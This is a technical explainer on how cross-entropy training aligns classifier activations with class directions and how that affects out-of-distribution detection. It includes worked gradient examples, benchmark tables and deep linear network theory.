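# How cross-entropy training aligns activations with class directions, and what this does to out-of-distribution detection

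## Class directions and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assigns every class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one, so no output means "none of these". A network trained only on animals and vehicles will still classify a photograph of an apple as some animal or vehicle, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the predicted digit received a probability of 91% on average. They note that such failures come without warning, so a medical model may return a confident but wrong diagnosis when it should have flagged the case for a human. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to catch unfamiliar inputs before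 anyone acts on the prediction.

One proposed reason unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect is that training may turn the network's internal representation of every picture, familiar or not, towards a small set of directions in the last layer that stand for the known classes.

### From an input to a class probability

A classifier has two pieces. A stack of layers turns the input x into a list of numbers h, the activation. A final linear layer then turns the activation into one score per class. For each class c this layer holds a weight vector w_c, with as many entries as the activation, and a single number b_c, the bias. The score, or logit, is

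z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where the dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In ResNet-50, a common image network, h has 2,048 entries, and a version for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection has 1,000 weight vectors in its final layer.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c)

This is the class posterior, the probability that the model gives to class y for input x. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

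Training adjusts all the layers to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one training input with correct class y is

L = −log p(y|x) = log(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(z_c − z_y))

averaged over the training set. If the class with logit 3 is the correct one, the loss in the example is 0.17; if the correct class is the one with logit 0, the loss is 3.17. The right-hand form shows that only the gaps between logits matter. It also shows that the loss never reaches zero. An image that the network already classifies correctly still yields a slightly lower loss if the gap widens, so the pressure on the activation continues after the answer is right.

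The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector to every weight vector shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The average of the weight vectors therefore doesn't affect which class has the highest probability. The class direction of c is the weight vector w_c, with this average subtracted when measuring angles. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between an activation and a class direction. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

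### Length and angle

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A logit is therefore

z_c = ‖w_c‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_c + b_c

where the double bars mean length and θ_c is the angle between w_c and h. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this form to treat length and angle separately. The length of the activation is the same for every class, so it cannot favour one over another. When the weight vectors have similar lengths and the biases are small, the class at the smallest angle wins.

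An activation's length still affects confidence. Suppose the biases are zero and the activation behind the logits 3, 1 and 0 doubles in length without changing direction. The logits become 6, 2 and 0, and the predicted class stays the same, but its probability rises from 84.4% to 98.0%. Under idealised assumptions about late training, *NEO* (2025), a paper on adapting trained networks to new conditions, likewise derives that the cosine alone determines the predicted class, while the length changes the distribution of the logits.

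*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) interprets an activation's length as the strength of the features that distinguish the training classes, and its largest cosine as how familiar their combination is. In its model, uncertainty grows when either one falls. An unfamiliar input could thus differ from a familiar one by having a shorter activation, an activation that points away from all the class directions, or both. *BootOOD* (2025) bases a training method on this distinction, with separate aims of pushing artificial OOD examples towards shorter lengths and towards directions that ID inputs do not occupy. However, neither difference is guaranteed. Nguyen and colleagues observed that OOD activations can also be long, which raises their logits and makes them look more familiar.

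### Familiar, near and far

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution the network was trained on. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a new photograph of a truck is ID. A photograph of an apple from the related set CIFAR-100 is near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD), because its class is new but it resembles the training data. A handwritten digit from MNIST is far-OOD, because its class is new and it also looks unlike the training photographs.

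These examples follow *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. In this benchmark, whether an image is OOD depends on its class and not on its quality, so a blurry dog remains ID for a network that learned dogs. The benchmark also uses Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, as near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 of its images because they overlapped with the CIFAR data.

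The border between near-OOD and far-OOD data is partly a convention. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing in visual domain. That rule becomes ambiguous with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sort the ImageNet test sets by how hard they are to detect. They class iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, as far-OOD, but the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD. A claim about "near-OOD inputs" therefore needs to name the data set.

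### Measuring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Here, a higher score always means a more familiar input. Papers often report two measures of detector quality. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

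Suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and 4 OOD inputs. Eighteen of the ID inputs score above 0.90, and the other two score 0.60 and 0.30. The OOD inputs score 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20. AUROC is the fraction of the 80 ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. The eighteen high-scoring ID inputs score higher in all 72 of their pairs, the input at 0.60 in two, and the input at 0.30 in one, so the AUROC is 75/80, or about 94%. Accepting every input that scores at least 0.60 admits 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%, and two of the four OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 50%.

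A detector can thus do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 against images of Gaussian noise. Using the softmax probability as the score, they obtained an AUROC of 81.8% and an FPR95 of 95.4%. Photographs usually scored higher than noise images, but nearly all the noise passed the threshold because the threshold has to be low enough to accept 95% of the photographs.

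Papers also differ on which group counts as "positive". Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, this changes FPR95 from 50% to 10%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

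### Four standard scores

The maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the winning class. It depends only on gaps between logits.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The score is log Σ_c exp(z_c), the negative of what they call the free energy. It retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels out. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had nearly identical softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

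*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance to out-of-distribution detection. It measures how far an activation h lies from the nearest class mean, relative to how widely training activations spread in each direction. The score is the largest value over classes of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), where μ_c is the mean activation of class c and Σ here is the covariance matrix shared by all classes.

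*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scores an input by the distance from its activation to the k-th closest training activation, after scaling all activations to length one. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the score depends only on the angle between the input's activation and that training activation, rather than the angle to a class direction.

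Zhang and colleagues measured all four on networks trained with cross-entropy. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
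| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

No score is best on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour distance is best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than the plain softmax score on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, where the Mahalanobis distance is barely above chance. Near inputs are usually harder to detect than far ones, but on CIFAR-100 the softmax score reached 80.27% for the near group and only 77.76% for the far group.

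### The claim

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, posit an explanation for part of this difficulty, as the intuition behind a detector of their own. It makes three assertions:

1. Cross-entropy training aligns the activations of ID inputs with the class directions.
2. The activations of OOD inputs inherit this alignment.
3. The shared alignment makes ID and OOD inputs hard to separate.

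Alignment with class directions needs separate evidence for in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It is less surprising for ID inputs, since the loss rewards a large logit for the correct class, and a small angle between the activation and that class's direction is one way to get it. The extreme case is neural collapse, a late stage of training in which, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises it, the spread within each class vanishes and the final layer lines up with the class means. But ordinary training never evaluates the loss on OOD inputs. Whether their activations also align depends on how the earlier layers generalise, which only measurements on OOD inputs can settle.

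Those measurements need a baseline, which could be either chance or the alignment of ID inputs in the same network. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given class direction is typically about 0.02 in absolute value, and the highest cosine with any of 1,000 class directions would be roughly 0.07. If the highest cosine is 0.3 for OOD activations and 0.7 for ID activations, the OOD activations are strongly aligned compared with chance but weakly aligned compared with ID inputs. Two papers could therefore report opposite findings about the same network and both be correct.

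Alignment does not necessarily harm detection either. If OOD activations lay at exactly the same angles as ID ones, they might still be shorter, or differ along directions that the final layer ignores. If they are somewhat less aligned, that difference may be enough for a detector. Nguyen and colleagues tested trained networks after discarding the biases and all the lengths, keeping only the cosines between activations and weight vectors. Classification accuracy barely changed, going from 94.84% to 94.82% for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for detection went from 91.29% to 92.49% for that network, and from 80.28% to 75.01% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. If the OOD activations had been aligned just as ID ones are, the AUROCs from cosines alone would have been close to 50%. So in these networks, tested mostly on far-OOD images, OOD activations shared the alignment of ID ones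 at most partially.

When Nguyen and colleagues replaced each weight vector with the mean activation of its class for the DenseNet, the AUROC rose from 75.01% to 89.11%. The two results would have been the same if the class means had pointed along the weight vectors, as they do under neural collapse. In this network they evidently did not, and the angle to the weight vectors lacked much of the information about unfamiliar inputs that the angle to the class means contained.

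## A three-class classifier worked by hand

Whether cross-entropy training aligns activations with class directions depends first on the direction in which the loss would move a single activation. We can derive this direction with a little calculus and check it by hand for a classifier with three classes and three-dimensional activations.

### The direction that lowers the loss

The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the direction in which a small change of the activation raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent, the basis of nearly all neural network training, moves the opposite way. Write p_k for the probability that the model gives to class k. For an input with correct class y, the loss is

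L = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising the logit z_k slightly increases the second term by p_k times the change. Raising z_y also lowers the first term by the full change. So the slope of the loss is p_k for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one, a result that *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) states as a lemma. Since z_k = w_k · h + b_k, the gradient of z_k with respect to the activation is simply w_k. Multiplying each slope by its weight vector, adding up and flipping the sign gives the downhill direction:

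−∂L/∂h = w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k = Σ_k p_k (w_y − w_k)

The two forms are equal because the probabilities add up to one. In the second form, the activation moves towards the correct class's weight vector and away from each rival's, in proportion to that rival's current probability. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) splits the same expression into a "pull" of (1 − p_y) w_y towards the correct class and a "push" of −p_k w_k away from each wrong one.

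In one symmetric case the result points exactly along the class direction. Suppose that the C weight vectors sum to zero and that the wrong classes are equally likely, so each has probability (1 − p_y)/(C − 1). The wrong classes' weight vectors then add up to −w_y, so the push also points along w_y, and the total is

−∂L/∂h = (1 − p_y) · C/(C − 1) · w_y

The factor 1 − p_y shrinks the movement as the model becomes more confident. With three classes, the downhill vector is 0.75 times as long as w_y when p_y is 0.5, and 0.015 times as long when p_y is 0.99.

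Real inputs usually have some rivals that are more likely than others. At the other extreme, a single rival k has all the remaining probability, and the downhill direction is w_y − w_k. If the weight vectors have equal lengths and are spread as evenly as possible, this direction is 30 degrees from w_y with three classes and almost 45 degrees with 1,000. The loss therefore always moves an activation to the correct side of its rivals, but when one rival dominates, it moves the activation only roughly towards the class direction.

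### One step for the activation

Take the weight vectors

w1 = (1, 0, 0), w2 = (−0.5, 0.866, 0), w3 = (−0.5, −0.866, 0)

with all biases zero. They have length one, sum to zero and stand 120 degrees apart. This arrangement is less artificial than it looks. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* examined the final layers of several trained image networks and found small biases, weight vectors of similar length and angles close to the evenly spread ones, although related classes such as dog breeds had weight vectors somewhat closer together.

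The three vectors lie in a plane, the class subspace of this classifier. The third coordinate of an activation has zero weight in every logit, so the third axis is the null space, the set of directions that affect no logit.

Let an input of class 1 have the activation h = (0.2, 0.3, 0.8). Its logits are 0.200, 0.160 and −0.360, its class posterior is about (0.395, 0.379, 0.226), and its loss is 0.929. The classifier is narrowly correct. The cosine between h and w1 is 0.23, because most of the activation's length lies along the third coordinate.

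The average of the weight vectors, weighted by these probabilities, is (0.092, 0.133, 0). Subtracting it from w1 gives the downhill direction (0.908, −0.133, 0), which is about 8 degrees off w1. The first coordinate equals 0.605 × 1.5, as in the symmetric formula. The second is negative because class 2 has a higher probability than class 3, so the activation moves away from w2 more than from w3.

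A gradient descent step of size 1 moves the activation to about (1.108, 0.167, 0.8). The probability of class 1 rises to 0.72, the loss falls to 0.325, and the cosine with w1 rises from 0.23 to 0.80. The third coordinate stays at 0.8 because the gradient is a linear combination of the weight vectors, which all have a third coordinate of zero.

With the weights held fixed, a second step brings the probability to 0.83 and the cosine to 0.88. After a hundred steps, the probability is above 0.99 and the cosine is about 0.98. The third coordinate is still 0.8, but it affects the angle less and less because the first coordinate keeps growing.

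### The matching step for the weights

The final layer trains at the same time as the layers below it. Since h multiplies w_k in the logit, the downhill direction for each weight vector is a multiple of h:

−∂L/∂w_y = (1 − p_y) h for the correct class, and −∂L/∂w_k = −p_k h for each wrong class

The correct class's weight vector moves towards the activation, and the others move away from it. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, points out that a single misclassified example thus moves several weight vectors in a coordinated way. A correctly classified example does too, as long as the model gives the correct class a probability below one.

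In the example, w1 gains 0.605 h and becomes about (1.121, 0.182, 0.484). The other two lose 0.379 h and 0.226 h. The following table compares a step of size 1 for the activation alone, the weights alone, and both together, all from the same starting point.

| | Probability of class 1 | Loss | Cosine between h and w1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.39 | 0.929 | 0.23 |
| Activation moves | 0.72 | 0.325 | 0.80 |
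| Weights move | 0.57 | 0.560 | 0.61 |
| Both move | 0.86 | 0.154 | 0.98 |

Alignment therefore comes from both sides. An activation can end up along its class direction partly because the class direction has turned towards it.

The weight step also changes the null space. The third coordinates of the weight vectors were all zero before the step and are 0.484, −0.304 and −0.181 after it, so the third coordinate of the activation now affects the prediction. This complicates an argument by Zöngür and colleagues, who call null-space directions "invisible" to the loss and conclude that the network keeps its random initial behaviour along them. The loss has no slope along a direction while it is in the null space, but a direction that is in the null space at the end of training may have been outside it earlier, when the loss could have shaped the activations along it.

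Over a training set, each weight vector adds up contributions from all the images. Yang and colleagues note that a rare class has few images to pull its weight vector and many from other classes to push it, so the weight vectors of two rare classes move in nearly the same direction and can merge. The evenly spread weights of the example assume classes of similar size.

### Why the length keeps growing

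Once the correct class has the largest logit, lengthening the activation without changing its direction lowers the loss, because the model becomes more confident. After the first step, the activation is (1.108, 0.167, 0.8), and doubling it cuts the loss from 0.325 to 0.072. For a wrongly classified input, lengthening the activation can raise the loss instead. If the original activation had belonged to class 3, doubling it would have raised the loss from 1.49 to 1.93.

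By the gradient formula, the component of the downhill direction along h is (z_y − Σ_k p_k z_k)/‖h‖, so lengthening h slightly lowers the loss exactly when the correct logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of all the logits. The largest logit always exceeds this average unless all the logits are equal. For correctly classified inputs, lengthening h therefore always lowers the loss, which has no minimum at any finite length.

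Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove the corresponding result for the logit vector, that scaling it up never lowers the probability of the winning class. They also tracked the vector's average length while training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The length grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for pictures of house numbers from SVHN, which the network never trained on. This is evidence that the loss affects unfamiliar inputs in at least one of the same ways, but not that it aligns their activations with class directions, since logits can also grow when activations or weight vectors get longer at the same angles.

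### What weight decay adds

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Theoretical work often simplifies the network by treating each activation as a free variable and penalising its squared length in the same way.

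Applied to the example with the weights fixed, the penalty adds −λh to the downhill direction. The activation comes to rest where the two parts cancel:

w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k = λh

The left side is a combination of weight vectors, so h must be one too, which makes its third coordinate zero. The second coordinate is also zero, by symmetry between classes 2 and 3. With λ = 0.1, the activation settles at about (1.79, 0, 0), where class 1 has a probability of 0.88. With λ = 0.01, it settles at about (3.05, 0, 0), where the probability is 0.98. The penalty lets the cosine reach exactly 1 at a finite length, instead of only approaching 1 as the activation grows without bound.

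The weaker penalty gives the more extreme probability. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) compares this effect of weight decay to that of a softmax temperature, which divides all the logits and so makes the probabilities milder or more extreme.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the simplified model when the weight vectors are also free to vary. It proves that with cross-entropy and weight decay, the loss is lowest only when the class means and weight vectors line up in an evenly spread arrangement like that of w1, w2 and w3. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction, so gradient descent has no worse local minimum to get stuck in. This strongly supports the claim that cross-entropy aligns the activations of training inputs, though the proof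 is for a model with no image and no lower layers.

In an actual network, weight decay acts on the weights of each layer and limits the activations only indirectly, so nothing forces the null-space part to zero. Zöngür and colleagues observe that the activations of trained networks still vary strongly along directions that have little effect on the output.

### What maximising the posterior leaves out

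The probability of seeing an input x together with a label y splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

The first part measures how likely the input is, and the second measures how likely the label is given that input. Out-of-distribution detection mostly concerns the first part, but cross-entropy includes only the second.

Changing the original activation from (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.3, 50) increases its length from 0.88 to 50 and reduces its cosine with w1 from 0.23 to 0.004. The logits, class posterior, loss and downhill direction stay the same. The maximum softmax probability and the energy score also stay the same, because both use only the logits. If the training activations all had third coordinates near 0.8, the new activation would be very unusual, and its nearest-neighbour distance to them would be much larger than before.

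The loss depends only on the differences between logits, so (10, 0, 0) and (−10, −20, −20) both give a loss of about 0.00009. Perera and Patel (2019), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, argue from this that a network may give a familiar input a low score for its own class, as long as the other scores are lower still. They illustrate the opposite failure with a network trained on 128 object classes that included calculators but not playing cards. A picture of playing cards received a very high calculator score because it activated some of the features that count in favour of "calculator" but not enough of those that count against it. This single example shows how an unfamiliar input can get a large logit when the loss was never computed on such inputs.

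Because the loss does not include p(x), nothing in training pushes unfamiliar inputs to stand out, but adding an estimate of p(x) does not reliably make them do so. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) treats the logarithm of Σ_k exp(z_k) as an unnormalised log p(x) and trains it together with the classifier. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the learned p(x) reached an AUROC of only 67%, while the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier reached 93%. Glow, a model trained to estimate the density of images, scored 5% because it nearly always rated the house numbers as more likely than the photographs. The joint model did better when the unfamiliar data were celebrity faces from CelebA, where its p(x) reached 75% against 62% for the ordinary classifier's softmax.

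### Adding one vector to every weight vector

Adding the same vector v to every weight vector turns each logit into

(w_k + v) · h + b_k = z_k + v · h

The factor exp(v · h) then cancels in the softmax, so all posteriors stay the same. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that the posteriors stay the same only if every logit shifts by an equal amount.

Adding the same vector v to every weight vector changes the angles but not the classifier's predictions. With v = (0, 0, 1), the first weight vector of the example becomes (1, 0, 1), and its cosine with the original activation rises from 0.23 to 0.81, which is as large as the gain from the training step. The cosine with the second weight vector rises from 0.18 to 0.77, so an analyst who measured raw angles might conclude that this activation is strongly aligned with both classes. Subtracting the average weight vector,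 here (0, 0, 1), restores the original cosines, which is the reason for comparing class directions only after this subtraction.

The shift also changes the energy score by v · h. This amount differs between inputs, so two classifiers with identical posteriors can rank the same inputs differently by energy.

The training updates from any one input leave the average weight vector unchanged, because the updates to the individual vectors, (1 − p_y) h for the correct class and −p_k h for each of the others, sum to zero. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this from the symmetry of the softmax. Under an idealised version of gradient descent, the sum of the weight vectors keeps its random initial value if there is no weight decay, and shrinks exponentially towards zero if there is. The paper's measurements on VGG-16, an image network, trained on Tiny ImageNet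 followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. Subtracting the average should therefore make little difference in a network trained for long enough with weight decay.

Subtracting the average does not remove a second freedom in the choice of weights and activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that any invertible linear change of the activations leaves the posteriors intact if the weights change to compensate. In the three-class example, we can multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 4 and divide the first coordinate of every weight vector by 4. The logits stay the same and the weight vectors still sum to zero, but the cosine between h and w1 rises from 0.23 to 0.68. The posteriors alone therefore don't determine how aligned a network is. Alignment has to come from the path that gradient descent takes and from weight decay, which penalizes these versions differently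 because their weights have different lengths.

### From free activations to a network

The example moved the activation directly, but a network computes its activations from images, so training can move them only by changing the weights of the earlier layers. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting update as the activation's gradient multiplied by a Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the activation changes with each of those weights. This update may not point in the downhill direction found above, and it can move the third coordinate even though the loss has no slope along it.

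Zhu and colleagues justify the free-activation model by noting that modern networks often have enough weights to give their training images almost any set of activations. That argument covers only training images. The earlier layers use the same weights for every image, so each update on a training image also moves the activations of inputs outside the training set, in directions that the loss does not control.

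## Deep linear networks, where every input ends on one line

A short calculation gives the direction in which one training step moves the activation of an unfamiliar input. For networks without nonlinear layers, theory also shows that training eventually moves the activations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs onto the same line.

### How a step on one input moves another

Write J(x) for the Jacobian of an input x, the table of how its activation changes with the weights of the earlier layers. A gradient descent step of size η on a training input x of class y changes these weights by

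η J(x)ᵀ (w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k)

where the bracket is the downhill direction for the activation of x. The activation of any other input x′ then moves by about

Δh(x′) ≈ η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ (w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k)

with an error that shrinks with the square of η.

*How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula, averaged over the training inputs, to study fine-tuning, where a network trained on one task continues training on another. The paper calls the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities the "energy" of the step (unrelated to the energy score). The final layer's weights turn this gap into a direction, and the matrix J(x′) J(x)ᵀ, called the kernel, determines how the activation of x′ moves in response. The energy depends only on the training input, so an unfamiliar input's activation can move far when the network misclassifies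 a training image, whatever the network predicts for the unfamiliar input. Once the network fits its training images well, all activations slow down. Ren and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the average distance an activation travels during fine-tuning is at most a constant times the average energy at the start, though they call the bound loose.

Whether x′ moves the same way as x depends on the kernel. The kernel can turn the movement of x away from the downhill direction but never reverse it, and this guarantee does not extend to other inputs. The two move in exactly the same direction if the kernel is a positive multiple of the identity matrix. In the simplest case, a single linear layer h = Bx, Ren and colleagues note that the kernel is the dot product x′ · x times the identity. The downhill direction in the three-class example was (0.908, −0.133, 0). With η = 1 and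 a dot product of 0.5, the activation of x′ moves by (0.454, −0.067, 0). With a dot product of −0.5 it moves the opposite way, and with a dot product of zero it does not move.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same linear set-up and relates it to the model with free activations from the previous section. In that model, the kernel is the identity when x′ and x are the same input and zero otherwise, so the model covers only training inputs.

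If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the dot product of two images is never negative. In a one-layer network, a training step on a photograph of a cat therefore moves the output for nearly every image towards the cat direction. Steps on images of other classes move it towards those classes' directions. At the start of training, when all classes have the same predicted probability and the same number of images, these movements cancel for an input that is equally similar to every training image. The output for an unfamiliar input moves towards a class overall only to the extent that the input resembles that class's images more than the others.

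A second linear layer changes the kernel. For h = B₂B₁x it becomes

(B₁x′ · B₁x) I + (x′ · x) B₂B₂ᵀ

where I is the identity. The second term stretches the movement along the directions in which B₂ already produces large outputs. Once B₂ favours one direction, steps on any training image tend to move all inputs along it. A nonlinearity can weaken this sharing. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative values with zero. In a single layer with ReLU, a coordinate of the activation of x′ moves only if it is positive for both x and x′, so two inputs that switch on different coordinates don't affect each other at all.

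The formula covers one step, but training an image network takes many thousands, and the kernel and the probabilities both change along the way. For deep linear networks, we can work out the result of all these steps.

### Why the layers line up

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 x

The result is still a linear function of x, so the extra layers don't allow any new classifiers. They do change how training proceeds, because the loss now depends on a product of weights. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the network needs only one output, f(x), which is the difference between the two logits. The cross-entropy loss becomes log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), and the last matrix W_L has a single row, the final weight vector. After subtracting their average, the two class directions are this vector and its opposite, so both lie on one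 line.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, analyse training on linearly separable data, where some hyperplane through the origin has one class on each side. They use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that the loss tends to zero, that every matrix grows without bound, and that each matrix, divided by its norm ‖W_j‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), approaches a matrix of rank one. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, drop an assumption about the data that the earlier paper needed to identify the limiting classifier, and give the limit as

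W_j / ‖W_j‖ → v_j v_{j−1}ᵀ

Here v_0, …, v_{L−1} are unit vectors and v_L = 1. The vector v_0 is the maximum-margin direction, meaning that the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to v_0 separates the classes with the largest distance to the nearest training input.

A rank-one matrix v_j v_{j−1}ᵀ maps any input x to (v_{j−1} · x) v_j. It keeps only the amount of x that lies along v_{j−1} and outputs that amount along v_j, which is the direction the next layer responds to.

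This alignment follows from a quantity that gradient flow leaves unchanged. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the difference

W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1} − W_k W_kᵀ

keeps its initial value throughout training. As the matrices grow, this fixed difference becomes negligible next to the two products, so the products nearly coincide. The first product records which directions layer k + 1 responds to, and the second records in which directions layer k produces output. The last layer is a single row and responds to only one direction. The layer below must therefore produce nearly all its output along that direction, which makes it almost rank one, so it also responds to one direction only. The same argument then applies to each layer further down. In a plot by Ji and Telgarsky, a three-layer linear network maps two well-separated circles of points, and each layer flattens the circles further onto a line.

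### Where an unfamiliar input lands

The limit describes the matrices, so it holds for any input they multiply. Chaining the first L − 1 layers gives

h ≈ c (v_0 · x) v_{L−1}

where c is the product of their norms. The final weight vector also points along v_{L−1}. Every activation with a nonzero v_0 · x is therefore a multiple of the final weight vector, and its cosine with the nearer class direction is 1. Inputs differ only in the sign and size of the single number v_0 · x.

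For example, training leads to v_0 = (0.8, 0.6) when one class contains (1, 1) and (1.75, 0) and the other contains their negatives. The dot product of v_0 with the familiar input (1, 1) is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and (1.75, 0) gives the same value. The unfamiliar input (5, −2) gives 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, and another unfamiliar input, (3, −4), gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

The angle doesn't help a detector here, since (1, 1) and (5, −2) both have a cosine of 1. A detector that treats longer activations as more familiar correctly rejects (3, −4), but rates (5, −2) as twice as familiar as any training input. The softmax probability of the predicted class also increases with length. If the norms of all the layers multiply to 1, this probability is 80% for (1, 1), 94% for (5, −2) and 50% for (3, −4).

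A score that compares an activation's length with those of the training activations could still detect (5, −2), because all the training inputs give 1.4 or −1.4. But the unfamiliar input (7, −7) also gives 5.6 − 4.2 = 1.4, the same activation as (1, 1), so no score computed from the last layer can distinguish the two inputs.

The two-dimensional example may make inputs like (5, −2) look more common than they are. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and in a space with that many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to v_0. An unfamiliar input pointing in a random direction would therefore behave much more like (3, −4) and get a short activation. But photographs don't point in random directions, so we can't infer from this how long their activations are.

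### Stopping before the limit

Training always stops after a finite time, when the matrices are not yet exactly rank one. Ji and Telgarsky bound what is left over. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its main directions. In each layer, the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the largest stays below a constant set by the initial weights, while the largest grows without limit. A similar bound holds for the squared cosine between the output direction of one layer and the direction that the next layer responds to. It is at least

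1 − a/s²

where a depends only on the initial weights and s is the largest singular value of the next layer. If a is 1, then s has to reach 10 to guarantee a squared cosine of 0.99. If the network starts from smaller weights and a is 0.01, then s = 1 is enough.

Suppose the example network has one hidden layer, and training stops when this layer multiplies the part of an input along v_0 by 10 and the perpendicular part by 0.5. The table shows the parts of the activations along the final weight vector and perpendicular to it.

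| Input | Part along | Part across | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 14 | 0.1 | 1.000 |
| (1.75, 0), familiar | 14 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| (5, −2), unfamiliar | 28 | 2.3 | 0.997 |
| (7, −7), unfamiliar | 14 | 4.9 | 0.944 |
| (3, −4), unfamiliar | 0 | 2.5 | 0.000 |

All three unfamiliar inputs now have a lower cosine than the familiar ones, though (5, −2) is only slightly lower. The part of the activation perpendicular to the final weight vector separates the two groups much more clearly, so it helps to detect unfamiliar inputs here. This part is the leftover random behaviour that Zöngür and colleagues expect in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. With more training, the part along the final weight vector keeps growing and the cosine approaches 1 for every input except (3, −4), but the perpendicular part doesn't necessarily disappear.

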